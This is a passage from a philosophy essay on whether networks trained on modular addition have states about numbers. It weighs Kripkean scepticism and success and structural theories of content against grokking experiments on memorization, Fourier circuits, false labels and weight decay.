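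On the seven-position clock, we can define a similar rival to addition that gives the sum for the 15 training problems and 0 for every other problem. The list described at the start, with its default reply of "0", computes this operation.

The larger clock used by Nanda and colleagues allows far more tables than the 7³⁴ that fit the small clock's training problems. Their 3,831 training problems leave 8,938 cells empty, so addition is one of 113⁸⁹³⁸ complete tables that fit the memorized sums, a number with 18,351 digits. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) draws the same comparison for language models, with the training data in the place of a person's past sums, and concludes that success on a finite set of examples cannot establish that a model has acquired the rule behind them. The question for a theory of content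 is a little different. What could make the memorizing network's states about addition rather than one of the other tables?

The count of rival tables shows that the training problems alone cannot make the network's correct answers about addition. Addition is much simpler than most of its rivals, but Kripke rejects simplicity as an answer to the sceptic. Training with weight decay does lead from these 3,831 sums to addition, so one might say that the answers are about addition because the network is developing towards that table. But suppose an experimenter copies the network at epoch 1,400 and switches off weight decay for one copy, which will then probably never grok. The two copies have identical weights at that moment, but on this proposal only one of them has states about addition. Someone who already thinks that content depends on a system's surroundings could accept this, but it is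 still strange for a state's content to depend on a setting that has not yet made any difference to that state.

One possible answer to the sceptic is that a person means addition because she is disposed to give the sum, even for problems that nobody has put to her. Kripke objects that some numbers are too large for anyone to have a disposition to add them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. The objection doesn't apply to the network's clock arithmetic, which has only 12,769 problems. The network has a definite response to each one, so its dispositions pick out a single complete table.

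That table isn't addition, because the memorizing network's dispositions fail to match addition on almost every unseen problem. The encyclopedia article *Rule Following* lists as a further problem that dispositions sometimes fail to match the rule. If the network's dispositions determined what its states were about, its "6" for 3 + 6 would be the right answer under its own operation, and it could never make a mistake.

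The pattern of errors makes it hard to believe that the memorizing network's wrong answers are slips, like those of a tired person who means addition. According to Barman and colleagues, a model that has learned a rule should apply it to new cases, or at worst become gradually less accurate as limits on memory or precision take effect. They found that language models were nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The memorizing network's accuracy drops just as steeply, exactly where the problems stop being ones it was trained on.

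Whether this helps depends on what the checker is. If it is the file of training labels, it has 3,831 entries and does not specify answers for the same 8,938 cells. Adding the held-out labels completes the table, and only addition fits the complete table. But training never uses the held-out labels, so replacing them all with random answers would not change any of the network's weights.

The program that computed the labels looks like a better candidate, since it can add any two positions on the clock. But Kripke argued, as Feser (2012) explains in *kripke contra computationalism*, that no physical feature of a computer settles whether it is adding or "quadding". We can call a strange output a malfunction only if we already know which program the computer is meant to run. The finite clock makes this worry less pressing, because someone could run the program on all 12,769 problems and inspect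 the results. But if one result were wrong, only the programmer's intentions would make it an error in an addition program.

Kripke's own solution is that an answer is right if it survives the corrections of a community. Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker has to answer to a continuing practice, whereas a model is only tested against a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record" of past judgments. A success theorist could still appeal to the people behind the record, who would mark "2" right for 1 + 1 whether or not that problem was in the training set. Their judgments do select addition, but they select it just as well for an untrained network, whose random answers the same people would mark by the same standard. We can therefore use human practice to decide which operation to judge a network by, but not to decide whether the network has any states about that operation.

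Teachers face a milder form of the problem and solve it well enough. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) describes how schools give exams but also ask pupils to show their work, because teachers learn more from the method than from the score. The essay suggests that inspecting a network's internal mechanism could serve the same purpose, and cites modular addition as a case where researchers have done this. This favours a structural criterion in practice, since the Fourier circuit determines every answer, whereas nothing in a stored list of 3,831 answers determines the next one. Kripke's sceptic could still say that the circuit, like any machine, is a faulty device for some other operation. But her doubt applies equally to calculators and people, so it does not count against the network in particular.

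### What else the states could be about

Even if the memorizing network has no states about numbers, it may have states about other things. The state that leads it to answer "2" to 5 + 4 could be about an input token, the pair of tokens, the answer token that the checker has stored, or a number. In ordinary use, the state would be correct whichever of these it was about. To separate the four possibilities, the table below shows whether the same state would be correct under each one if it occurred in three other situations.

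| Content of the state | 5 + 4, with "6" stored by mistake | 6 + 3 | 5 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input token: the first token is "5" | correct | incorrect | correct |
| Pair: the tokens are "5" and "4" | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Answer token: the stored label is "2" | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| Number: the sum is 2 | correct | correct | incorrect |

Contents about input tokens are the easiest to defend. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) collects several tests for what an internal state represents. The state should respond to the thing it represents, respond most strongly to that thing only, and help produce behaviour appropriate to it. The paper's main example is a state in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge's name, descriptions of it in several languages and pictures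 of it. When researchers set the state's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

Even in the memorizing network, the embedding for "5" passes all these tests for the token "5", because it occurs when and only when that token is an input, and the network's answers depend on it. It passes them equally well for the number five, because the network only ever receives five as that token. The state in Claude has a better claim to be about a bridge and not about a word, because many different words and pictures produce it. An adding network could have a similar claim if an experimenter gave it the same number as a numeral, a word and a row of dots, and all three produced a common state. The network after grokking also receives five only as a single token, so in this respect its claim is no better than the memorizing network's.

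Contents about pairs fit a list, because a list needs a separate entry for 5 + 4 and can keep it apart from the entry for 6 + 3. Whether a real memorizing network has separate states like these is an empirical question that its success on the training problems doesn't settle.

The strongest rival to number content is content about the answer token. A state that means "the stored label is '2'" is correct exactly when the training program would mark the answer correct. This content explains the network's success on random labels as well as on sums, so the substitution argument doesn't count against it. It also doesn't cover unseen problems, so the number of ways to fill the empty cells doesn't matter.

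This rival is a problem for premise 4. A success theorist can hold that passing the checker is enough for a state to have content and still conclude that the content is about labels. Success theories would then not imply that the memorizing network has number content. Like structural theories, they would imply that its correct "2" for 5 + 4 is not about the number two. To keep the two kinds of theory in disagreement, a success theorist has to show that the history of the labels, or the practice of the people who made them, gives the network's own states a content about sums.

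## Arithmetic structure in networks that still answer wrongly

The argument that the two families disagree about the memorizing network also assumes that the network uses no structure that mirrors addition. Restricted loss had already revealed such structure in a transformer that still failed on most unseen problems. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, looked for it even earlier in training, as memorization was completed. He trained small networks on the 97-position clock, identified the waves in their weights, and built new networks from those waves alone. The new networks could add long before the originals could.

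The original networks have one layer of 256 neurons and no attention. Each neuron adds a weight for the first number to a weight for the second and, like the transformer's neurons, outputs the total only if it is positive. Swaroop trained them on 30% of the table (about 2,823 problems) with weight decay, from 15 random starting points. He saved each network when it first got 99% of its training problems right, and again at the end of training. He also repeated the training after replacing 5% to 30% of the training labels with false answers.

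### What one neuron contributes

In the finished networks, most neurons have input weights that form square waves. A square wave stays near a high value for half of each cycle and near a low value for the other half, instead of rising and falling smoothly.

A neuron for the seven-position clock shows how this helps with addition. Suppose its weight for the first number is 1 if that number is 2, 3 or 4, and −1 otherwise, so the wave is centred on 3. Its weight for the second number is 1 for 5, 6 and 0, and −1 otherwise, so that wave is centred on 6. The total is positive only when both weights are 1, which happens for 9 of the 49 problems. The sums of those nine problems run from 0 to 4, and the most common is 2. The neuron therefore helps if its output weights favour 2 and, less strongly, the answers on either side of it, so that its output wave is centred on 3 + 6, which is 2 on this clock.

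The general rule concerns the phases of the three waves, which give the positions of their centres as angles:

output phase = phase for the first number + phase for the second number

In the example, the input phases are 154.3 and 308.6 degrees. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle of the number 2. In the special case where both numbers share the same input weights, the output phase is twice the input phase, as He and colleagues found.

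A single neuron's output indicates the sum only crudely. This one gives the same output for 4 + 5 as for 2 + 5, and none for 5 + 4. But across many neurons the errors largely cancel, as in He and colleagues' networks. Swaroop built networks for the 97-position clock by hand, with randomly chosen phases that obeyed the rule. Networks with 16 neurons got about 7% of problems right, those with 256 got 98.5%, and those with 512 got practically all of them.

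### Rebuilding a network from its waves

To rebuild a trained network, Swaroop first finds the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights for the first number. He then reads a phase from each of the neuron's three sets of weights and replaces the learned weights with clean waves of that frequency and those phases. He gives all the waves the same height and sets the biases, the constants that neurons add to their totals, to zero. His most successful version uses square waves for the inputs and smooth ones for the outputs.

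The table shows average accuracy on unseen problems for this version.

| False training labels | Original, when memorization is complete | Rebuilt from it | Original, at the end of training | Rebuilt from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00% | 85.2% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 84.0% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 78.0% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.10% | 67.6% | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The top row shows ordinary grokking. At the end of memorization, the original network solves almost none of the unseen problems, but a network built from its waves solves most of them. In the bottom row, the original network never generalizes, but a network built from its final waves adds almost perfectly. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already contains rather than discovering a new one.

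An accuracy of 0.00% is worse than guessing, which would get about 1% right. There is a simpler explanation for this than the network detecting the right answer and avoiding it. No answer appears twice in any row or column of an addition table, so a network that handles an unseen problem by reusing the answers to training problems that share a number with it in the same place will always be wrong. On the small table, the training problems that share a number with 5 + 3 in this way have the answers 2, 3 and 6, and the right answer is 1. False labels break this pattern, which may be why the early accuracy rises slightly with noise.

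### How much the idealization supplies

A critic could say that the rebuilt networks can add because Swaroop's procedure puts his own knowledge of addition into them. An examiner who turned a pupil's muddled working into a correct proof would likewise be testing her own ability as well as the pupil's.

He has a good reply to the simplest form of this objection. When he applied the procedure to random weights, the rebuilt network got about 1 in 97 problems right, no better than guessing. Correct answers therefore require phases that fit together as well as clean waves of equal height, and only training could have made the phases fit.

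But part of the rebuilt networks' success comes from the rebuilding procedure, which makes all the neurons equally strong, something the early networks had not done. When Swaroop kept the learned wave heights and biases instead, accuracy at the end of memorization fell from 85.2% to 55.2% for networks with no false labels. Across all the noise levels and wave shapes he tried, it was between 37% and 63%.

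The early pattern is faint in his measurements of individual neurons, which come from three of the starting points. He scores a neuron by dividing the strength of its strongest frequency by the average strength of all its frequencies. Random weights score between 2 and 3. In the finished networks, about 233 of the 256 neurons score above 7.5, his threshold for calling a neuron structured. At the end of memorization, none does, and the average score is 2.57, the same as for random weights. Only 16% of neurons then have the same strongest frequency in all three sets of weights. This is far more than chance would produce, but the procedure gives every neuron a single shared frequency, so it imposes a match that most neurons lack. The phases in the early networks do tend to obey the rule, with a correlation of 0.68 across all neurons, where 1 would be perfect.

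The early structure is thus a weak statistical pattern spread over hundreds of neurons, and a bare list of sums might contain as much. Someone who knew about the Fourier circuit could fit waves to a list of 2,823 correct sums and obtain a machine that adds, yet structural theorists would not say that the list has a structure that mirrors addition. Swaroop's procedure adds less than this fitting does, because it does not use the labels and treats each neuron separately. Even so, extracting an adder from something is weak evidence that the thing contained one, unless the extraction is simple.

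Extraction can also fail on a network that does add. Swaroop tried neurons with other response rules, including tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and −1. The finished tanh networks got 99.6% of unseen problems right, but their rebuilt versions only 0.8%. Their phases obey the rule only up to a half-turn, which flips a wave upside down, so a procedure designed for the ordinary rule scrambles them. With neurons that square their totals, the networks rebuilt from the end of memorization got every unseen problem right, although the originals got none. Wang and colleagues found that tanh networks generalize poorly in their set-up, so these networks' behaviour also depends on the details of training.

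Swaroop got similar results with other moduli and numbers of neurons, but he studied only one task and one type of small network. His result therefore does not show that Nanda and colleagues' transformer contained an equally usable pattern at epoch 1,400.

### True sums and false labels in one network

Experiments with false labels provide better evidence because they make the stored table differ from the facts of addition, as Williams's test for an exploited correspondence requires.

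Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks of 500 neurons on half of the table for the 97-position clock, with random labels on 35% of the training problems. Without weight decay, the networks learned nearly all the labels, true and false, and also got nearly all the unseen problems right. Some neurons had weights concentrated on a few frequencies, and the rest had weights with no clear wave.

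Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time to find out what each group did. When they started with the least wave-like neurons, accuracy on the false labels fell, while accuracy on true labels and unseen problems stayed high. When they started with the most wave-like ones, accuracy on true labels and unseen problems fell, but the network still reproduced the false labels. The wave-like neurons therefore supported correct answers to both training and unseen problems. This is close to a direct demonstration of exploitation, since success at addition depends on the neurons whose structure mirrors addition, while success at matching false labels depends on other neurons.

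With strong weight decay, the networks got every unseen problem right but matched the labels on only about 65% of the training problems, because they gave the true sum wherever the label was false. Suppose a network answers "2" to 5 + 4 although its training label was "6". Someone who thinks its states are about stored labels has to say that it is wrong about the label, and that all its errors of this kind happen to be true sums. It is simpler to say the states are about sums. The memorizing network provides no such evidence, because it has no false labels to correct.

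Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, went much further, with up to 80% false labels on the 113-position clock. They trained on half of the table, so at the highest noise level only about 1,300 of roughly 6,400 training labels were true. The networks answered unseen problems poorly. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. In networks with enough neurons, accuracy on unseen problems became nearly perfect. The removed parts, run as a separate network, mostly reproduced the false labels.

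This filter adds less than Swaroop's procedure because it does not change the height or phase of the remaining waves. The critic's objection is therefore weaker here. However, Liu and Lu examined networks at the end of very long training, so their result does not support Swaroop's claim about the end of memorization. They describe the rule as learned but masked by the frequencies that store the false labels.

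They also point out that the filter relies on knowing to look for waves. When they instead selected whole neurons by a measure that did not assume waves, accuracy improved much less. Under heavy noise, the two functions are apparently mixed within the same neurons, whereas in Doshi and colleagues' networks they were divided neatly between neurons. In a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output weights raised accuracy on unseen problems from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowered accuracy on the false labels from 100% to 36.8%.

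False labels also help show whether a memorizing network treats sums differently from arbitrary answers. Liu and Lu found that at the very start of training, networks learn false labels slightly faster than true ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of an addition table, which never repeats an answer in a row or column. Early in training, a change that favours one problem's assigned label also helps other problems that have the same label and share a number with it. If a tenth of the labels in a full table are false, a problem with a false label has about two such related problems on average, compared with 0.2 for a problem with a true label.

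So a network memorizes sums somewhat differently from random answers, contrary to the substitution argument. But this difference has little to do with addition, since any table that never repeats an answer in a row or column would produce it. A second finding by Wang and colleagues is more relevant. They measured how much each part of the training data contributed to the growth of the wave-like neurons, and almost all of it came from the true sums. The waves grow because some of the labels are true sums, even while other parts of the network are storing false ones.

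### Present in the network, or in use

The memorizing network seemed to succeed without structure. These experiments add the opposite case, a network whose structure mirrors addition but which solves hardly any unseen problems. They also show that researchers need to measure separately whether a structure is present and whether the network uses it.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, do this by dividing a network in two. The encoder, which is everything up to the last layer, turns each problem into an activation pattern. The readout, which is the last layer, turns that pattern into scores. At each stage of training, they keep the encoder fixed and train a new readout, called a probe, on the same training problems. If the probe does better on unseen problems than the network itself, the activation patterns contain something useful that the network's own readout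 does not use. They found that the activation patterns improve gradually before grokking, while the readout remains fitted to the training problems. The experimenter still adds the probe, but it replaces only one layer and learns from the training problems instead of from a theory of how addition works.

Kitouni's informal post *Some thoughts on Grokking* describes something similar in a transformer for the 59-position clock. The embeddings form a circle after grokking, and that circle is already there very early in training, except for the order of neighbouring numbers. However, he found it by plotting the early embeddings along the two main directions of the final ones, so he used the finished network to decide where to look.

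Structure does not always appear this early. In *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026), networks learned a different kind of arithmetic, and the quality of their internal states stayed fairly low until grokking, then rose sharply with accuracy. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) includes runs that pushed the network towards the right structure. In those runs, states for unseen problems with the same answer began to resemble one another thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped. But across the study's 95 runs, the embeddings never finished concentrating on a few frequencies unless the network also generalized. Partial structure can exist for a long time without success on unseen problems, but complete structure without that success may require something like false labels to prevent it.

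An observer can extract the waves from the network that Swaroop trained, but they do not decide its answers. The success of a rebuilt network that exploits the waves cannot show that they meet the exploitation condition in the original, because the rebuilt network is a different system. Likewise, a forester's success in reading tree rings does not show that the tree uses them. Most structural theorists, unlike Cummins, need evidence that the waves do something in the original network.

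Arithmetic structure might affect a network's scores without ever changing an answer. Suppose that a network for the seven-position clock contains the Fourier circuit at a fifth of its full strength, along with stored material that adds 2 to the score for "6" on the unseen problem 1 + 1. The circuit adds 0.6 to the score for "2" and subtracts 0.1 from every other score, so the network wrongly answers "6", by 1.9 to 0.6. Removing the circuit would leave that answer unchanged but lower the probability of "2" from 14% to 7%. At three-fifths of the circuit's full strength, the network would correctly answer "2", by 1.8 to 1.7. The weak circuit therefore contributes nothing to success on this problem if success means giving the right answer, but it already contributes if success means low loss, which training rewards.

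The second standard suits structural theorists who treat exploitation as a matter of degree. By this standard, a network plausibly exploits the early waves to some degree. The phases in Swaroop's networks were random at first, so they probably came to fit together because this lowered the training loss a little. But the pattern could be a by-product of other changes, and Nanda and colleagues' transformer did not yet depend on its key frequencies at this stage.

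Swaroop did not test whether the early waves affect the early network's answers, and Nanda and colleagues' method would be hard to copy here. Swaroop's finished networks use nearly all the frequencies, so removing those frequencies would remove almost everything. A better experiment would shift each neuron's strongest output wave by a random angle, which would destroy the fit between the phases without changing the size of any wave. If this raised the loss on training problems by more than equally large random changes to the weights did, the network would already be using its match with addition while getting every unseen problem wrong. If it did not, the early waves would be real but have no effect on the answers, like the small differences in colour between neurons in Shea's example.

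## When content begins according to each version of the two theories

If the early waves don't affect the answers, most structural theorists will say that number content begins only when the waves start to do so. Nanda and colleagues measured when the key frequencies began to matter in their 113-position network, so we can date when that network met this condition and those set by the other versions. The dates below are again inferences from the theories.

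| Version | Number content begins | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bare correspondence, with no need for exploitation | Epoch 0 | The 113 random embeddings all differ, so some relation among them mirrors addition |
| Checker-only | Epoch 0 | The untrained network already gives answers, and a checker can mark them |
| Track-record | About epoch 1,400 | The network now answers all its training problems correctly, and its weights owe much of their size to those answers |
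| Exploited correspondence | Gradually, from about epoch 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises, so the training answers depend more and more on the key frequencies |
| Whole-range | About epoch 10,000 | Accuracy on unseen problems jumps to nearly 100% |

The dates for the success theories depend on the disputable assumption that a state leading to a right answer is about a number rather than a stored label.

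Neither family of theories consistently dates content earlier than the other. The weakest version of each gives epoch 0, and the latest date comes from a success theory. Success theorists date content earlier than structural theorists only if we compare the track-record version with exploited correspondence. Even then, content on the exploited-correspondence version emerges gradually, starting at the date the track-record version gives.

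### How firm the dates are

The two versions that date content to epoch 0 would do so whatever happened in training, even if the network never grokked, so they don't capture what changes during grokking. A theorist such as Cummins, who doesn't require exploitation, can avoid this date by accepting only natural relations, such as the angles between embeddings. Content would then begin when regular waves form in the weights, perhaps during memorization, as in Swaroop's smaller networks.

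The track-record date is an average over thousands of problems. The 23-position network that He and colleagues studied first learned the training problems whose reversed form was also in the training set (for example, 5 + 4 and 4 + 5). Meanwhile, its accuracy on the other training problems fell to zero, and it learned those later. If each state needs its own track record, the network acquires number content one problem at a time.

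Weight decay gives a rough idea of how much right answers have shaped the weights. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, it shrinks every weight by a thousandth per epoch. A random starting weight that did nothing to lower the loss would be about a quarter of its original size at epoch 1,400 and less than a ten-thousandth at epoch 9,400. So part of the network may still be left over from its random start at the end of memorization.

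*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) suggests that this part could include the embeddings. It argues that networks first fit modular addition in a "kernel" regime, where they recombine features that have hardly changed since the start, and generalize only after leaving it. If so, right answers played no part in producing a memorizing network's embeddings, and only the later weights have a track record. But the analysis covers two-layer networks, and the faint waves that He and colleagues found at the end of memorization suggest some features had already changed by then.

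Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a more general doubt about whether theories of this kind can date the beginning of content. Wu argues that teleosemantics explains what a system's representations represent, but not how the system first comes to have them. Selection can favour a state for guiding behaviour only if the rest of the system already uses it as a guide, and that use is part of what needs explaining. Wu sees a similar difficulty in Fred Dretske's theory, in which a learning period turns a state that merely carries information into a representation.

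The difficulty is smaller for an adding network. Experimenters build the path from the embeddings to the scores before epoch 0, and we can describe how training changes the weights along it without calling anything a representation. But this doesn't settle when the term "representation" starts to apply. Wu's standard requires the system itself to register its failures, and in these experiments only the training program does so.

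On the whole-range version, the date when content begins depends on how many exceptions the theory allows. At "nearly 100%" accuracy, the network may still get some of the 8,938 unseen problems wrong. If the theory allows no exceptions, content would begin only once the network gets all of them right.

A simulation by Varma and colleagues is a harder case for this version. It stores two tables, one with the right answer to every problem and another with right answers to the training problems and wrong answers to the rest. Training changes only how strongly each table contributes to the scores. With suitable settings the simulation groks, meaning that its loss on unseen problems drops long after its training loss does. A whole-range theorist would say that number content begins when the loss on unseen problems drops. By the exploitation standard it never begins, because both tables merely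 list answers.

### Two mechanisms behind one answer

In the real network, stored material and the circuit contribute to the same answers for thousands of epochs. The next table shows three stages of an imaginary network, for the seven-position clock, in which both also contribute to the same answers. On the training problem 5 + 4, both mechanisms favour "2" over every other answer. On the unseen problem 1 + 1, the circuit favours the correct "2", but the stored material favours "6" as strongly as it favours "2" on 5 + 4.

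| Stage | Lead from the circuit | Lead from stored material | Loss on 5 + 4 | Loss on 5 + 4 without the circuit | Answer to 1 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.7 | 6.3 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 6 |
| Middle | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.17 | 2 and 6 tie |
| Late | 6.3 | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.38 | 2 |

The answer to 5 + 4 is "2" at every stage, with the same loss. It would still be "2" if an experimenter removed either mechanism, because the other alone would put "2" ahead. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The loss without the circuit shows that success on 5 + 4 depends increasingly on the circuit. Counting only right answers would miss this dependence, so the exploitation date in the first table relies on measuring success by loss.

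An exploitation theorist could say that in the middle stage the network has number content to a degree, perhaps in proportion to the circuit's share of the lead, which goes from 10% to 50% to 90%. This fits the measurements, and Beckmann and Queloz also present grokking as a gradual amplification of the circuit. But it is hard to say what half a content would be, since a state with the content that the sum is 2 is correct if the sum is 2 and incorrect otherwise. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski treat similarity as a matter of degree, but a poor map of Paris is still entirely a map of Paris, and in the same way the network's reliance on the circuit varies by degree while its content does not.

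We could instead treat the two mechanisms as separate vehicles. The part of the scores at the key frequencies would be about sums from the time the network first relied on it, and the rest would be about stored labels or about nothing. The middle stage would then contain two ordinary vehicles that happen to agree. This works well for the networks of Doshi and colleagues, in which different neurons supported the true sums and the false labels, but less well for networks that mix the two functions in the same neurons, as Liu and Lu found under heavy noise.

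Varma and colleagues divide the scores into a contribution from the circuit and a contribution from the stored material. They can describe what the circuit contributes, but they don't know how the stored material works, so they treat the rest of the scores as its contribution. Because both mechanisms favour the same answers on training problems, they can mistake some of the stored material's contribution for the circuit's.

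Where nobody can separate the vehicles, it may be indeterminate for a while whether the network's states are about sums, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man losing his hair is bald. Someone who knew every weight might still have no reason to say that the content began at epoch 5,000 rather than epoch 5,100. This seems acceptable, since the strengths of the two mechanisms already explain the network's answers and nothing else depends on the choice.

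A threshold would give an exact date, and a natural one is the point at which the circuit starts to contribute more than the stored material. In the imaginary network, the answer to 1 + 1 changes from "6" to "2" at that same point, so the exploitation and whole-range versions would give the same date. Varma and colleagues' measurements of a real run don't show the two changes happening together. The network answered all its training problems correctly by step 200, and by step 1,500 the circuit was adding more to the right answer's score than the stored material was. But loss on unseen problems started to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. Varma and colleagues warn that their measure tends to overestimate the circuit's contribution, so the real crossing point may have been later.

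The mixed stage can also last. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 problems from the 113-position table, far fewer than usual. At least six showed what they call "semi-grokking", ending with middling accuracy on unseen problems. Their main example reached 83%. Another network, trained on 1,532 problems, stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs before it rose to 100%.

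A whole-range theorist has to decide whether 55% is enough for content. Limiting the range to the problems the network gets right would not help, since every network succeeds across a range chosen that way. The exploitation version handles this case more easily, because its defenders can say that the network relies on the circuit for all its answers and that stored material sometimes outweighs the circuit.

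### Why the circuit wins

Varma and colleagues explain the circuit's eventual success by its efficiency, which means how large a score a mechanism produces from a given size of weights. Once all the training answers are right, larger scores for those answers still lower the loss, and larger weights produce larger scores. Weight decay pushes the other way. Training therefore tries to minimize

loss on the training problems + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

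where α is the strength of weight decay.

Suppose that stored material needs twice as much weight as the circuit to produce the same lead. A lead of s then adds s² to the weight penalty if it comes from the circuit and (2s)² if it comes from stored material. For a total lead of 5, the penalty is 100 with stored material alone and 25 with the circuit alone. It is lowest with a mixture, where the circuit provides 4 and stored material provides 1, for a penalty of 16 + 4 = 20. In networks with several layers, doubling every weight more than doubles the scores, so the penalty can be lowest when the network uses only the more efficient mechanism. Varma and colleagues show that either outcome can occur in their simulation.

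Each extra training problem makes memorization less efficient but not the circuit, so there should be a critical training set size at which the two are equally efficient. Below that size, memorization is more efficient and prevails. Semi-grokking occurs near that size because the two mechanisms are about equally efficient there.

Grokking also requires the circuit to develop more slowly than memorization. When Varma and colleagues made the two tables in their simulation develop at the same speed, loss on unseen problems fell at the same time as training loss. When they made the general table less efficient, loss on unseen problems never fell. They leave open why the circuit develops more slowly in real networks. The kernel regime is one possible reason.

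The largest gap in this account, as they acknowledge, is that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why weight decay nevertheless often seems necessary. Once a network answers all its training problems correctly, its updates mostly scale up the scores it already produces, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Eventually the right answer's score is so far above the others that the computer rounds away their contribution. In the usual 32-bit format, adding less than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves it at 1. The loss is then exactly zero and learning stops.

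To prevent this, Prieto and colleagues changed the formula that converts scores to probabilities so that it grows more slowly as the scores rise. Networks trained on 40% of the 113-position table then grokked without weight decay, while their total weight rose substantially. Chou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on modular addition with the same pattern. Grokking therefore doesn't require the weights to shrink. Prieto and colleagues also tried removing the part of each update that only scales up the scores. The networks then generalized quickly, without overfitting first. In such a network, the track-record and whole-range dates would nearly coincide, so the gap between them depends on the training method.

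In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) go further and claim to refute the link between grokking and weight decay. They trained networks partly on the outputs of another network that had already grokked. These networks generalized without weight decay, from too few training problems to grok on their own. But the other network's outputs contain information that labels don't, which weakens this evidence. Networks trained on 30% of the table with neither those outputs nor weight decay did not grok within 15,000 iterations.

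Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the role of the weights more directly by rescaling them after every step to hold their total size at a chosen level. The networks grokked both above and below the level at which they normally grok, but each 10% increase in total size roughly doubled the delay. The size of the weights thus seems to affect when a network groks rather than whether it does. This is compatible with the efficiency account, since a mechanism that gets a higher score from weights of the same total size still has an advantage when that size is fixed.

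*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) objects that small weights might result from generalization instead of causing it. It also argues that what matters is the size of each update relative to the weights. Keeping the weights larger makes each update relatively smaller, so the experiment by Truong and colleagues doesn't fully separate the two explanations. However, they report that changing the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, altered the delay only about twofold, while changing the size of the weights altered it about nineteenfold. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that penalties on other measures of the weights can also lead to grokking, so the account may need a broader definition of efficiency.

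Varma and colleagues' account is well supported for networks trained with weight decay, where it predicted semi-grokking and ungrokking before anyone had reported them. It does not fully explain grokking in general.

### Can past success explain the circuit?

The checker passes all 3,831 training answers at both epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400, so the circuit that forms in between doesn't turn any failing training answers into passing ones. This is a problem for the track-record version, which says that a state has content only if it exists because its answers passed. If the answers would have passed without the circuit, their passing doesn't seem to explain why the circuit exists. The stored material could then have number content while the circuit, which actually adds, had none.

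A track-record theorist can reply that training responds to the loss, which can still fall. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) points out that a correct answer continues to incur loss until its probability is 1. The theorist can therefore replace the pass-or-fail standard with a graded one. This changes the theory, which now explains a state by how confidently the network gives the right answer.

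But lower loss doesn't by itself explain why the circuit displaces memorization. Prieto and colleagues' finding that updates mostly scale up existing scores suggests that the loss mainly reinforces whatever the network already does, including memorization. On Varma and colleagues' account, the circuit has an advantage because it is more efficient, producing the same scores with smaller weights. A critic could conclude that the circuit exists because it is efficient, and that its success is irrelevant.

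This conclusion goes too far. Weight decay alone would shrink every weight to zero, so a mechanism survives it only by contributing to right answers. Suppose all the animals in a species have hearts that pump well enough, and a new kind of heart pumps equally well with less energy. The new heart would spread because it uses less energy, but its function would still be to pump blood. Likewise, the circuit can be there because it gives right answers with smaller weights, even though a mechanism with larger weights was already giving them.

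The case for the circuit also gets stronger as training continues. Once the stored material has shrunk enough, the network would get training answers wrong without the circuit, so even a pass-or-fail checker helps to explain why the circuit persists. On the track-record version, therefore, the stored material has its track record by about epoch 1,400, while the circuit acquires one during circuit formation if lower loss counts as success, and not before cleanup if only verdicts count. In Prieto and colleagues' runs without weight decay, nothing removes idle weights, so the theorist would have to appeal to how the circuit grew instead of why it persists.

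Efficiency also helps determine which problems the circuit's content covers. The circuit's past successes were all on training problems, so they fit a narrow content about those problems as well as they fit addition. But the circuit was more efficient than a list of answers because one procedure covered all the training problems, and the same procedure covers the unseen ones. This is a reason to include the unseen problems in the content. A track-record theorist who gives this reason, though, has to appeal to how the mechanism works, which is what structural theorists think matters.

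### How a network can lose content

In Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments, networks that had learned the whole 113-position table continued to train on only 390 to 1,494 of its problems. Accuracy on the rest fell to nearly zero with the smallest training sets and settled at middling levels with intermediate ones. The networks still correctly answered all the problems they continued to train on. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. The efficiency account predicts this, because changing that strength doesn't change which mechanism is more efficient.

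| Version | What happens to number content during ungrokking |
|---|---|
| Bare correspondence | It remains, because the embeddings still differ from one another |
| Checker-only | It remains, because a checker can still mark the answers |
| Track-record | It depends on whether a state's origin or its recent upkeep matters |
| Exploited correspondence | It fades as the answers stop depending on the circuit |
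| Whole-range | It ends when accuracy on the removed problems falls |

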